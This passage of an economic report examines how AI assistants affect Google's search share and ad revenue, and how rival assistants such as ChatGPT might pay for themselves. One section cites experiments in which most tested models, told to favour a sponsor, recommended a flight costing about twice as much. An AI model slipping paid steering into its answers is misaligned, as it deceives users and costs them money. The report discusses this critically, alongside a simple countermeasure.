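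OpenAI's ratio allows a rough correction to Google's market share. If Google handles 100 queries and has 90 percent of the conventional market, the other search engines handle about 11. Adding 20 for ChatGPT gives a total of 131, so Google's share is 100 ÷ 131, or about 76 percent. This result depends heavily on the ratio, so the table shows the share for several ratios.

| ChatGPT searches per 100 Google queries | Google's share |
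|---|---|
| 0 (the usual measure) | 90% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 (OpenAI's figure) | 76% |
| 40 | 66% |

Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reports a similar estimate for October 2024 by Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro. He gave Google 83.5 percent of the market and ChatGPT 4.3 percent, or about 5 ChatGPT prompts for every 100 Google searches. He counted every prompt as a search, left out apps, and included sites such as YouTube and Reddit in the market, so his figures can't be combined with OpenAI's to show a trend.

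The 76 percent figure could be too high or too low. ChatGPT is the only chatbot it includes. Adding Claude or Perplexity would lower it, while adding Gemini would raise it, since Gemini belongs to Google. Counting the questions that ChatGPT answers without looking anything up would also lower it, perhaps by a lot. Using the ratio from Comscore's 2025 data would put it back near 87 percent.

The drop from 90 to 76 percent also doesn't measure lost searches, because Google handles the same 100 queries in both calculations and only the market around it has grown. If a quarter of ChatGPT's 20 searches would otherwise have gone to Google, Google would have had 105, so it has lost about 5 percent. If all 20 would have, it has lost 17 percent. The loss could be larger still, because one question to ChatGPT about heat pumps may replace five searches on Google. None of these percentages translates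 directly into lost revenue.

### What about local models?

This evidence covers only hosted assistants. Comscore records a computer's web requests, and a local model that answers from its own parameters makes none.

The closest thing to evidence on local models is the study by Padilla and colleagues, because the chatbots of 2023 mostly answered without looking at the web, as a local model does when it is offline. Regular users of those chatbots eventually made about a fifth fewer searches, and the searches they dropped were the informational ones that a laptop model handles best. A good local model could plausibly have a similar effect on its users. But the people in the study only had to open a website, whereas people usually have to choose, download and set up a local model. If a household did that and stopped searching, Comscore's data would show the drop in searches but not the use of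 a chatbot.

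## What happens to Google's advertising revenue when an answer replaces a list of links?

Google's advertising revenue can fall even if the number of searches doesn't, because its AI answers may earn less than the results pages they replace. The evidence so far differs between Google's two kinds of AI answer. An AI Overview leaves the rest of the results page in place, and the best experiment found no change in how often people click on ads when one appears. AI Mode replaces the whole page, and Google's own executives say it earns less.

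### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment on people's own computers for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded two weeks of each person's browsing in January and February 2026.

It also removed every AI Overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and it sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95 percent of the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few could have behaved differently because they had guessed the purpose of the study.

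The extension recorded when Google had produced an Overview, even if the participant never saw it. This let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kind of search with and without an Overview. The table gives averages from their April 2026 draft.

| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches where Google produced an Overview** | | |
| Clicks on ordinary results, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
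| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Searches where it didn't** | | |
| Clicks on ordinary results, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The last two rows are a check, since both groups saw the same page for those searches, and their clicks barely differ. In this draft, when Google produced an Overview, showing it cut ordinary clicks by 38 percent. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the revised figures, a 39.8 percent fall in ordinary clicks and a 34.5 percent rise in searches without an ordinary click. Clicks on ads didn't change in either version.

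The websites lost visitors, but the experiment detected no loss of ad clicks for Google. One reason is that Overviews tend to appear on searches that produce fewer ad clicks. In 100 average searches, the 42 with an Overview produced about 0.8 ad clicks and the other 58 produced about 2.9, nearly four in five of the total. PPC Land reports that 71 percent of the searches in the revised paper were informational, and that the loss of ordinary clicks was clear only among these. Agarwal and Sen found no detectable effect for navigational and transactional searches, though they had far fewer of them.

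The result for ads is weaker than the result for ordinary clicks, and Agarwal and Sen say they measured ad clicks less precisely. A change smaller than 0.005 clicks per search rounds to zero, and 0.005 is a quarter of 0.02, so rounding could hide a fairly large effect. A few hundred people are also too few to affect ad auctions, so the experiment can't show how advertisers will change their bids once Overviews are everywhere. Bids could rise or fall. For example, a shop that loses its free visitors may pay more for ads to replace them.

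By contrast, Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the click rate on ads from 42 client organisations fell 68 percent between June 2024 and September 2025 on searches with Overviews, according to PPC Land. But a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed in those 15 months, including Google's choice of which searches get an Overview. The experiment avoids that problem, so it is better evidence of how people behave. It doesn't show what will happen as Google adds Overviews to searches where more people want to buy something.

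The findings on ordinary clicks in the Pew Research Center's observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), are consistent with the experiment. The study followed 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked on a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of the pages with an Overview, against 16 percent of the others. The researchers loaded the results pages in April to see which had Overviews, so some pages may have differed from what people saw. They make no claim about cause.

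### Did the Overviews make people search more?

Google argues that AI makes people search more, which would make up for lower earnings per search. In the experiment, people with Overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks, five more than people without them. The margin of error is about 17 searches either way. The result is consistent with no effect, but also with a one-fifth increase in searches, so the experiment can't rule out Google's argument.

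Participants were equally satisfied with Google and found information just as easily with or without Overviews, so it is slightly odd that Google pays to produce them. Google is probably trying to keep people from switching to ChatGPT, but two weeks is too short to see whether that works.

The AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks on outside websites per search, against 0.52 for people using Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which if anything raises the AI Mode figure. But many people dropped out of this group or installed another extension to get the ordinary page back, and those who stayed rated the quality of the information at 2.9 out of 5, against 4.0 in the usual group. They had to use AI Mode even to find their bank's website, so their ratings may be harsher than those of people who choose it. The April draft gives no figure for ad clicks in AI Mode,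 the number that matters most for Google's revenue.

### Alphabet's third quarter of 2026

Company accounts fill part of that gap. Alphabet's "Search & other" revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 12 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) cites Alphabet's quarterly filing, which shows that paid clicks rose 8 percent and the average price per click rose 4 percent. Together, these increases give revenue growth of about 12 percent (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123).

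They match almost by definition, because Alphabet calculates the price per click by dividing its click revenue by the number of clicks. The count also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store, so it covers slightly more than search.

Growth had been faster earlier in the year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, put second-quarter growth at 17 percent in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). According to the filing, paid clicks rose 11 percent over the first nine months, so they must have grown by about 12 or 13 percent in the first half.

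| 2026 | Search revenue | Paid clicks | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +19% | | |
| Second quarter | +17% | | |
| First half, worked out from the filing | about +18% | about +12 or 13% | about +4% |
| Third quarter | +12% | +8% | +4% |

So the whole slowdown came from clicks, while the price of a click kept rising at about the same rate.

The slowdown is also milder than it looks in the first column, because the third quarter of 2026 is compared with a stronger quarter a year earlier. Search revenue grew 10 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 15 percent in the third. Measured over two years, growth slowed from about 31 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to about 28 percent in the third.

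Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but gave no figure. If they grew by more than the 8 percent that paid clicks did, Google got fewer paid clicks per query than a year earlier. If queries grew by 15 percent, for example, paid clicks per query fell by about 6 percent (1.08 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.94).

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode's limited advertising income had contributed to the slowdown, but he didn't say by how much (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). This is the best direct evidence that answers bring in less advertising revenue than links, because an executive has little reason to admit it voluntarily.

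Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6 percent on 29 October in response to the results, its worst day in more than 20 years of trading, according to Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The fall cut Alphabet's market value by nearly $500 billion.

Not all of that reflects on AI Mode. Total revenue of $127.58 billion was only 0.3 percent below what analysts expected, according to ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, attributes the fall in Alphabet's share price to fears about spending on AI, and Fortune also points to that spending. Net income fell 24 percent, mostly because Alphabet's investments in other companies lost value, which is unrelated to search.

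### How low can AI Mode's earnings go?

A small model shows how faster query growth and lower earnings per query combine. Suppose the number of queries grows by a fraction g in a year. A share s of this year's queries goes to AI Mode, and each of those earns m times as much as an ordinary query. Last year nobody used AI Mode, and the earnings of an ordinary query don't change. This year's revenue divided by last year's is then

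revenue factor = (1 + g) × (1 − s(1 − m))

The first bracket is the growth in queries. The second is the average earnings per query, relative to the full amount. A share 1 − s of queries earns the full amount and a share s earns m times that amount, so the average is 1 − s(1 − m).

If g = 15 percent, s = 20 percent and m = 0.5, revenue is 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 times last year's. Google handles 15 percent more queries but earns only 3.5 percent more revenue. These inputs are invented, because Alphabet publishes none of them. With the same g and s, revenue stays flat if m is about 0.35 and falls if m is lower. The table keeps g at 15 percent and varies s and m.

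| Share of queries in AI Mode | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.4% | +9.3% | +12.1% |
| 20% | −2.3% | +3.5% | +9.3% |
| 40% | −19.5% | −8.0% | +3.5% |

With growth of 15 percent, revenue can't fall while AI Mode's share is below 13 percent, even if AI Mode earns nothing. At a share of 40 percent, AI Mode has to earn about two thirds as much as ordinary search to keep revenue level. The risk to Google's revenue therefore grows as AI Mode becomes more popular, unless m rises too. A higher price per click would also help. With the 4 percent rise from the third quarter, the 3.5 percent revenue gain in the first example becomes 7.6 percent.

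One way to misuse the formula is to treat the fall in earnings per query as the revenue Google loses to AI Mode. Suppose Google had 100 searches last year, each earning one unit. This year it has 115, and the 23 in AI Mode earn half a unit each, so it earns 92 + 11.5 = 103.5 units. If people would have made all 115 searches on ordinary Google anyway, it would have earned 115, and AI Mode has cost it a tenth of its revenue. If the extra 15 searches exist only because of AI Mode, Google would otherwise have earned 100, and AI Mode has added 3.5 percent. Pichai credits Alphabet's AI investments with driving the growth in queries, which is closer to the second case, but nobody outside Google has the data to check this.

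The other mistake is to use the wrong m. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 queries show ads and total revenue is $45. Suppose 200 of the queries without ads move to AI Mode, and nobody buys anything there either. AI Mode then earns nothing per query, so the formula with s = 20 percent, m = 0 and no growth predicts that revenue will fall by a fifth, but Google still earns $45. To be useful, m has to compare the same question asked in ordinary search and in AI Mode. AI Mode's average earnings could be low simply because people go there with questions that never earned anything. Schindler's remark suggests that this is only part of the explanation, since moving those questions wouldn't have slowed revenue growth.

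### Questions that never carried an ad

Google can lose many trivia searches to chatbots, or to models running on people's laptops, without a visible drop in its reported revenue, and it saves the cost of answering those searches.

Google could lose revenue later. People tend to go back to the tool they used last. Someone used to asking ChatGPT how vaccines work may well ask it whether to buy a heat pump, and that question is worth money to Google. A chatbot that gets the first question can also suggest the next step, as Google does when people start there and move on to a site like Zillow.

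Advertisers may follow their customers elsewhere, which would lower the prices Google gets, as happened when shops dropped out of the auction for hiking boots. Suppose Google eventually loses a tenth of the 200 queries with ads in the $45 example as well, and weaker bidding cuts the price of a click by 5 percent. Revenue would fall from $45 to about $38.50. These numbers are also invented, but the delay they illustrate matters, because Google's accounts would look healthy while people were changing their habits.

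I would expect the first sign in the accounts to be slower growth in paid clicks. That growth did slow in the third quarter, but a shift of Google's own users to AI Mode would have the same effect, and Schindler attributes the slowdown to AI Mode. We can't separate the two causes using the filing.

Google also sells ads on other companies' websites and apps, through a business called Google Network. When Overviews keep people on the results page, fewer reach those sites. Google showed 14 percent fewer Network ads in the third quarter, and the part that serves websites shrank while the part that serves apps grew. This fits the experiment, but could have other causes. The effect on Google is small in any case. Advertisers paid 14 percent more per thousand ads shown, Network revenue rose 1.4 percent to $7.45 billion, and Google passes much of that on to the site owners.

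### Putting ads into the answers

Google is trying to raise m by putting more ads in its answers. According to PPC Land, Schindler said in July 2026 that earnings on searches with AI Overviews remained encouraging, even as Google extended Overviews to more commercial searches. He was describing his own company's product and gave no figure, but his claim is consistent with the experiment.

AI Mode is further behind. Abu-Fadel reports that Google is extending ads there to more countries and, in the United States, introducing "multi-turn" ads, which can appear later in a conversation. The accounts don't show how quickly these changes will close the gap.

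One obstacle to keeping ad revenue is that an answer may have room for fewer ads than a list of links. Suppose a search for hiking boots shows two ads. Alder's ad, at the top, gets ten clicks at $1.67 each, and Birch's, in second place, gets six at $1.74 each, so Google earns $27.14. If an answer has room only for Alder's ad and it still gets ten clicks, Google earns $16.70, about 62 percent as much. Alder's price per click doesn't rise, because Birch is still the rival it has to beat. The single ad would need 17 clicks to earn as much as the two ads did.

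Putting more ads in a conversation would fix the shortage of ad space, but people may resent ads that interrupt an answer more than a block of ad links they have learned to skip. People also have less reason to click on anything when an answer settles their question than when they see a page of links.

On the other hand, Google learns much more about what somebody wants from a conversation. Pichai says that AI Mode searches are about three times as long as ordinary ones, and that a fifth of them involve voice, images or documents. Someone who writes that they have wide feet, a budget of $150 and a trip to Scotland in March is much closer to buying than someone who types "waterproof hiking boots", and a shop with the right boots should pay more to reach them. If Alder and Birch both raised their bids by two thirds for such a customer, Alder would pay $2.78 a click, and ten clicks on its ad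 in the answer would bring Google $27.80, more than it earns from two ads on the page.

Longer questions could raise or lower the price of a click, depending on how many advertisers want the same narrow customer. A very specific request may match only one shop, and then Google gets its minimum price. The 4 percent rise in the third quarter is an average over everything, so it can't show what is happening inside AI Mode.

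### What the answers cost

A list of links is cheap to produce because Google has done most of the work in advance, while a language model has to compute each word as it writes. In February 2023 John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Since then the cost of running a model has dropped enormously.

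By a rough calculation, generating answers would cost Google about 4 percent of its search revenue. Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, and its search revenue for 2024 was $198 billion, so it earned just under 4 cents a search, or about $40 for every 1,000. Roodman and Bye's price for answering a hard science question was $0.0004. Answering a search would cost more because the model must first read several web pages. If it costs ten times as much, 0.4 cents, and 420 of the 1,000 searches get an Overview, as in the experiment, the answers cost $1.68. At Roodman and Bye's price they cost 17 cents.

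Google's own costs may be higher or lower, but they would have to be several times higher to threaten the profit on search as a whole. AI Mode is a greater risk to that profit, because one conversation can involve many answers and, by Schindler's account, brings in less money. Google also pays for every answer, including answers to the many questions that bring in nothing. A local model has an advantage here, since whoever runs it pays for the electricity.

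Alphabet's total spending looks far more alarming than this. It spent over $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, more than its operating income of $40.58 billion. It also burned through more cash than before, as measured by free cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on property and equipment. Rijo adds that Alphabet has promised to make another $924.4 billion of purchases in the coming years.

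But most of that can't be the cost of answering searches. Alphabet also trains new models and rents computing power to other companies through Google Cloud, whose revenue doubled to $30.71 billion. Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue fell from 72 percent to 64 percent in a year, mainly because Cloud grew so fast.

Cloud also accounts for most of the growth in profit. Its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion. Operating income for the rest of Alphabet, including search, rose by about 7 percent, from $27.6 billion to $29.5 billion, while revenue at Google Services, the division that contains search and YouTube, rose 11 percent. A European fine of about $3.5 billion lowered the 2025 figure, which inflates that 7 percent. The rest of Alphabet also includes YouTube, self-driving cars and a good deal of AI research, so this isn't a measure of search profit. But it suggests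 that the extra $6.8 billion of search revenue is adding less to Alphabet's profit than one might expect from the 30 percent growth in its total operating income.

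## How can a rival assistant pay for itself?

Alphabet can cover AI Mode's weak earnings with profits from ordinary search and from Cloud. A rival has to fund a model, access to a web index and distribution for its assistant. OpenAI relies mostly on subscriptions, sales to businesses and investors' money. It began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by November they made up about 4 percent of its revenue.

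### Who pays for what

There are four main ways to fund an assistant, and they put the costs on different people.

| Source of money | The model | Search access | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | the company, until advertisers cover it | the company | the company, which needs a large audience before advertisers will come |
| Subscription | subscribers, who often cover free users too | subscribers | the company, usually through a free version |
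| Commission on purchases | shops, which may raise their prices | shops | the company, with help from shops that take part |
| The user's own hardware | the user runs it, and whoever gave it away trained it | the user | nobody |

Most companies use more than one of these. Meta, for example, may use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on its other services (Qiu and Mei, 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*). The table also leaves out investors, who cover an assistant's losses. OpenAI was reportedly burning more than $17 billion a year at the start of 2026 (Ground News, *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion in 2025*).

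### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT shows ads to people on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. The first format was a sponsored link with a small picture at the bottom of the chat. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought it looked harmless and much like Google's first ads 25 years ago, but expected it to become far more sophisticated. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI was also testing display ads in October.

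ChatGPT uses one system to write the answer and another to pick the ad, so a fault in the ad system can't delay a reply. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are chosen. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It looks for ads with similar embeddings, and a language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. A second-price auction weighted by relevance, much like Google's, picks the winner, and advertisers pay per click or per thousand views. The launch price was reportedly about $60 per thousand views.

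OpenAI has described how it targets ads in two ways. In February it said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads. In August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that past chats and memories were not used. Qiu and Mei mention past chats only for personalised ads, so whether OpenAI uses them may depend on a user's settings.

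OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. Its annualised ad sales, which scale up a short period's sales to a full year, were $100 million in March (EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*), $1 billion by the end of August and more than $2 billion in November. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, then gave a figure of $3 billion, but she was extrapolating from Cyber Monday, the biggest online shopping day of the year, and warned against overselling the figure (Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*).

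OpenAI still looks likely to miss the $2.5 billion of ad revenue it told investors to expect in 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even on the generous assumption that sales ran at an annual rate of $1 billion from April to August, $2 billion in September and October, and $3 billion in November and December, they would total $1.25 billion, half the target. Google sells $2.5 billion of advertising in about three days, based on the $82 billion third quarter reported in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026).

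The forecast for 2030 is $100 billion, or about $36 from each of an assumed 2.75 billion weekly users. At the $2 billion rate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users bring in about $1.67 each a year, the price of one click on Alder's boots ad. The advertising group WPP Media projects the same $100 billion for 2030, but for all generative AI ads worldwide, with much of it going to Google (Axios (2026)). The two totals can both be right only if OpenAI takes the whole market.

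Advertisers' early results were mixed. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that 14.35 percent of ChatGPT's ads were unrelated to the prompt, and that the share was above 50 percent in some categories, such as relationships. People clicked at a reasonable rate, but the ads did poorly after the click. In late August agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Advertisers still kept coming, though some may only have been spending a trial budget.

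### Why search advertising is hard to copy

Google earned $63.35 billion from search in the third quarter, or about $253 billion a year at that rate. If ChatGPT really has a fifth of Google's search volume and earned as much per search, it would take in about $51 billion a year. It earns $2 billion, or 4 percent of that. Even if its volume is only a twentieth of Google's, it earns about 16 percent as much per search. Part of the gap exists because the ads are ten months old and subscribers on the more expensive plans never see them.

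The number of bidders explains more of it. OpenAI said in October that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, which was then extending ads to 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). That averages about 1,100 per country across all products and services, and some of those advertisers will have stopped. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, counted 147,273 advertisers in a two-month experiment that covered only some of the US users of one search engine. An assistant with few advertisers will often have only one bidder for a request. In the boots auction, Alder paid $1.67 a click with two rivals and 89 cents with none.

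Advertisers also need to know which sales came from their ads. If one in 20 people who click buys boots, and the shop makes $40 on a pair, a click is worth $2. A shop that can't tell which buyers came from the ad has to guess and will bid low to be safe. Google has spent two decades connecting clicks to purchases, and each reported sale helps its software find the next buyer. OpenAI is building the same kind of system. It opened a self-service tool for advertisers in May, and most campaigns now include bidding by the click or by results, according to Axios.

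The third ingredient is intent. ChatGPT should do well here because people tell it what they want to achieve, but mostly they aren't looking to buy anything. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study using OpenAI's own data, found that only about 2 percent of messages were about products to buy. Search engines also get a lot of trivial queries, but people have had 25 years to form the habit of using one when they're about to spend money.

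There is some evidence that ChatGPT can send shops good customers. Qiu and Mei cite a 12-month analysis of 973 shopping sites in which visitors who followed unpaid links from ChatGPT bought more often than visitors from social media ads. That is a fairly weak comparison, since people on social media usually aren't there to shop.

### When the ad is part of the answer

On a results page, people can see where the ads stop. In a written answer, an ad could be one sentence among ten, such as "For wide feet, most hikers choose Alder." A reader can't tell whether Alder paid for it. They also can't notice that the answer left out a competing brand, Cedar, because that would require comparing it with the answer the model would have given without payment.

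Qiu and Mei found no major company that documents selling such sentences. As of May 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both put labelled ads below the answer. Copilot comes a little closer to mixing ads with answers, because it introduces the ad with a line explaining how it relates to the conversation.

Experiments suggest why companies might be tempted to put ads in a chatbot's answers. Qiu and Mei cite studies in which people often failed to notice ads woven into the answers, and found those answers at least as helpful as ad-free ones. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models to favour a sponsor. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The newer paper also found that briefly asking for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold across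 ten open models, and to zero for two from OpenAI. This defence works only for people who suspect that the recommendations are sponsored.

These experiments show what a model will do when its operator asks, not that any assistant does it now. OpenAI has a strong reason not to, since ads bring in about 4 percent of its revenue and much of the rest depends on users' trust. That reason could weaken if ads grow. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI forecasts $280 billion of revenue for 2030, so the $100 billion it expects from ads would be more than a third of that.

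### Would people leave for an ad-free assistant?

Sahni and Zhang's experiment is the best evidence that search ads don't drive people away, though it predates chatbots. A widely used search engine split 3.3 million US users into two groups for two months. One group saw the usual page. The other saw a page with some of the less valuable ads moved from the middle to the right-hand column and more ordinary results in their place.

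People who saw more ads made 2.47 percent more searches and clicked on ads 4.2 percent more, whereas they should have used the engine less if they disliked the ads. Revenue was between 4.3 and 14.6 percent higher. People who had earlier searched for a competing engine, and so presumably found it easiest to leave, increased their use by more than the average user.

Sahni and Zhang's explanation is that ads show people businesses that the ranking system has been slow to move up. A new shop has few links from other sites, so it ranks low, but it can buy an ad. In the experiment, the newest tenth of websites got 10 percent more visitors when ads were prominent. Usage also rose more for searches where the ordinary results were poor or repetitive.

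The experiment compared showing some ads with showing slightly more, so it can't show what people would do if they saw no ads. It also tested labelled links on a page of links. An assistant that reads ten pages before answering may find the new shop on its own, which would make the ad less useful. The benefit also depended on the ads being relevant, and ChatGPT's ads often weren't in August.

More recent evidence on chatbots is limited. Schwartz reports that ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in the two months before November, while OpenAI was adding countries to its ad programme. It might have grown faster without ads, but users did not leave in large numbers. In experiments described in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users preferred an assistant with ads and paying users preferred a subscription. This is weak support for either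 side, because each group was judging an imagined product and chose roughly what it already had.

OpenAI also lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* questions whether the trade is worth it. The share of users who accept it would be a better test of that than any survey, but OpenAI hasn't released that number.

Some companies have tried to do without ads. Anthropic bought a Super Bowl commercial to announce that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. It can afford to because it earns most of its money from businesses. Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, but the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the company was phasing out ads because its executives feared people would start to doubt the answers. By May, Perplexity's help page said that advertisers couldn't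 pay to appear among its product suggestions.

Neeva is the closest thing to a direct test. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded it to offer an ad-free search engine paid for by subscribers. Neeva closed its consumer service in 2023. The founders wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine. So Neeva's failure shows only that disliking ads wasn't enough to make many people switch.

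### What subscribers can cover

A $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT brings in $240 a year, as much as ads currently earn from about 144 average users. But few people subscribe. Friar put the number at about 35 million in mid-2025, roughly 5 percent of ChatGPT's about 700 million weekly users.

A $240 annual subscription is expensive compared with what Google earns from a household's searches. A household that makes 35 searches a week, as ChatGPT's new users did in Shi and colleagues' data, brings Google about $73 a year at 4 cents a search. Google earns more than that average from American households, but still less than $240 a year from most of them. Subscribers pay for help with writing, coding and study, and search is included.

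A budget of $1.67 a year per free user pays for about eight answers a week if each costs 0.4 cents to generate, the figure used earlier for a search answer. If each answer also needs a web search at $7 per 1,000, the list price of Microsoft's Web IQ, the budget pays for about three. OpenAI surely gets better terms than that, and models keep getting cheaper, so ads could plausibly cover the cost of light users before long.

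OpenAI doesn't need to rely on ads yet, because businesses now supply more than half of its revenue, according to the investment research firm Sacra. ChatGPT can therefore take searches from Google for years, though not indefinitely, without earning much from them. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from late September to the end of November, below its projections. It has told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. It also has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which gives it more time.

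A law could also limit the use of ads to fund an assistant. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a wider cap on ads and finds a trade-off that fits OpenAI's position. Fewer ads make a free assistant less annoying, but the company earns less from free users and so has less reason to give them a good model.

### Agents that shop

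An AI agent carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Agents could hurt Google more than chatbots have, because they threaten the searches people make just before buying something.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that its user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is under 3 percent of the two countries' population, and people who set up an account may not let the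 agent spend their money. Neither company has said how much its agents buy.

Suppose somebody tells an agent to buy waterproof boots for wide feet for under $150. The agent compares prices and stock at a few shops and orders a pair. Nobody sees a page of ads, so Alder and Birch have nothing to bid for on Google. The shops still want the sale, so the agent's owner could charge them a commission. When OpenAI launched its checkout service in 2025, it said shops would pay a small fee on completed purchases. Microsoft and Perplexity also have checkout services, and Google has a system for letting agents buy.

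A commission may bring in much less than ads do. If one in 20 people who click on Alder's ad buys boots, Alder pays Google $33.40 for each sale. A 5 percent commission on $150 boots is $7.50. To earn as much per sale as Google does, the agent's owner would have to charge 22 percent, and a rival agent could undercut that. Google could therefore lose far more revenue to agents than their owners earn, with shoppers and shops keeping the difference. Of the outcomes discussed, this comes closest to information access becoming a commodity.

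Shops can refuse to cooperate with assistants. Amazon blocks OpenAI's crawlers while buying ads in ChatGPT (Scanlon, 2026, *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*). It would like ChatGPT's users to choose products on Amazon, where it can show them its own ads. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity to stop that company's browser from shopping on Amazon for people. Amazon is the largest online shop in the United States, so an agent that can't use it is a poor substitute for searching.

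Sellers can also influence agents without paying the agents' owners. Qiu and Mei cite research in which shopping agents favoured products that appeared in certain positions on the page or had a platform's endorsement, and sellers gained sales by rewriting their product descriptions. Shops could shift some of their spending on Google's ads to people who write such descriptions.

### Who pays for an open assistant?

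An open-weight model on a laptop avoids most of these problems, since its user pays for the machine, the electricity and any web searches. But the people who wrote the assistant earn nothing from it. If 10 million people each spent $2.50 a month on searches for their local assistants, the $300 million a year would go to Brave or Microsoft.

The developers couldn't raise money through ads or fees, as a gatekeeper does, because anyone could publish a free copy without ads. The same freedom to copy stops a new gatekeeper from forming.

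Donations can support free software, but not on the scale of Google's spending. The foundation behind Wikipedia, probably the most successful example on the web, takes in roughly $200 million a year. That might be enough to maintain a modest search index, since Brave built one as a small company, but it is 1 percent of what Google reportedly paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine. Mozilla, which makes the free browser Firefox, gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default.

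An open assistant is more likely to reach ordinary users if a company with another source of income adopts it. A phone maker could include one to help sell phones, and a company such as Brave could give one away to sell searches. Either could pay for an index and distribution, but it would then choose the assistant's search engine, and Google could pay to be chosen.

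## How far do defaults, habit and Google's own products protect it?

Google pays large sums to be the default search engine, and it owns the most widely used browser and phone operating system. These defaults and products protect it well against other search engines. They did little to stop people from trying ChatGPT, but Google is now using them to put its own AI in front of the same people.

### What Google pays for

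Most searches start in a browser's address bar or a phone's search box and go to the default search engine. Google controls the default in Chrome, its own browser. It pays to be the default in other browsers, such as Apple's Safari, Firefox and Opera, and has contracts with phone makers such as Samsung. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) reports that 70 to 80 percent of all queries come from browsers and search apps where Google is the default.

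The US court that ruled against Google in 2024 found that it spends about $26 billion a year on these deals, equal to about 17 percent of its 2021 search revenue. Roughly $20 billion a year goes to Apple. An economist testifying for Google at the trial revealed that Google pays Apple 36 percent of what it earns from searches in Safari.

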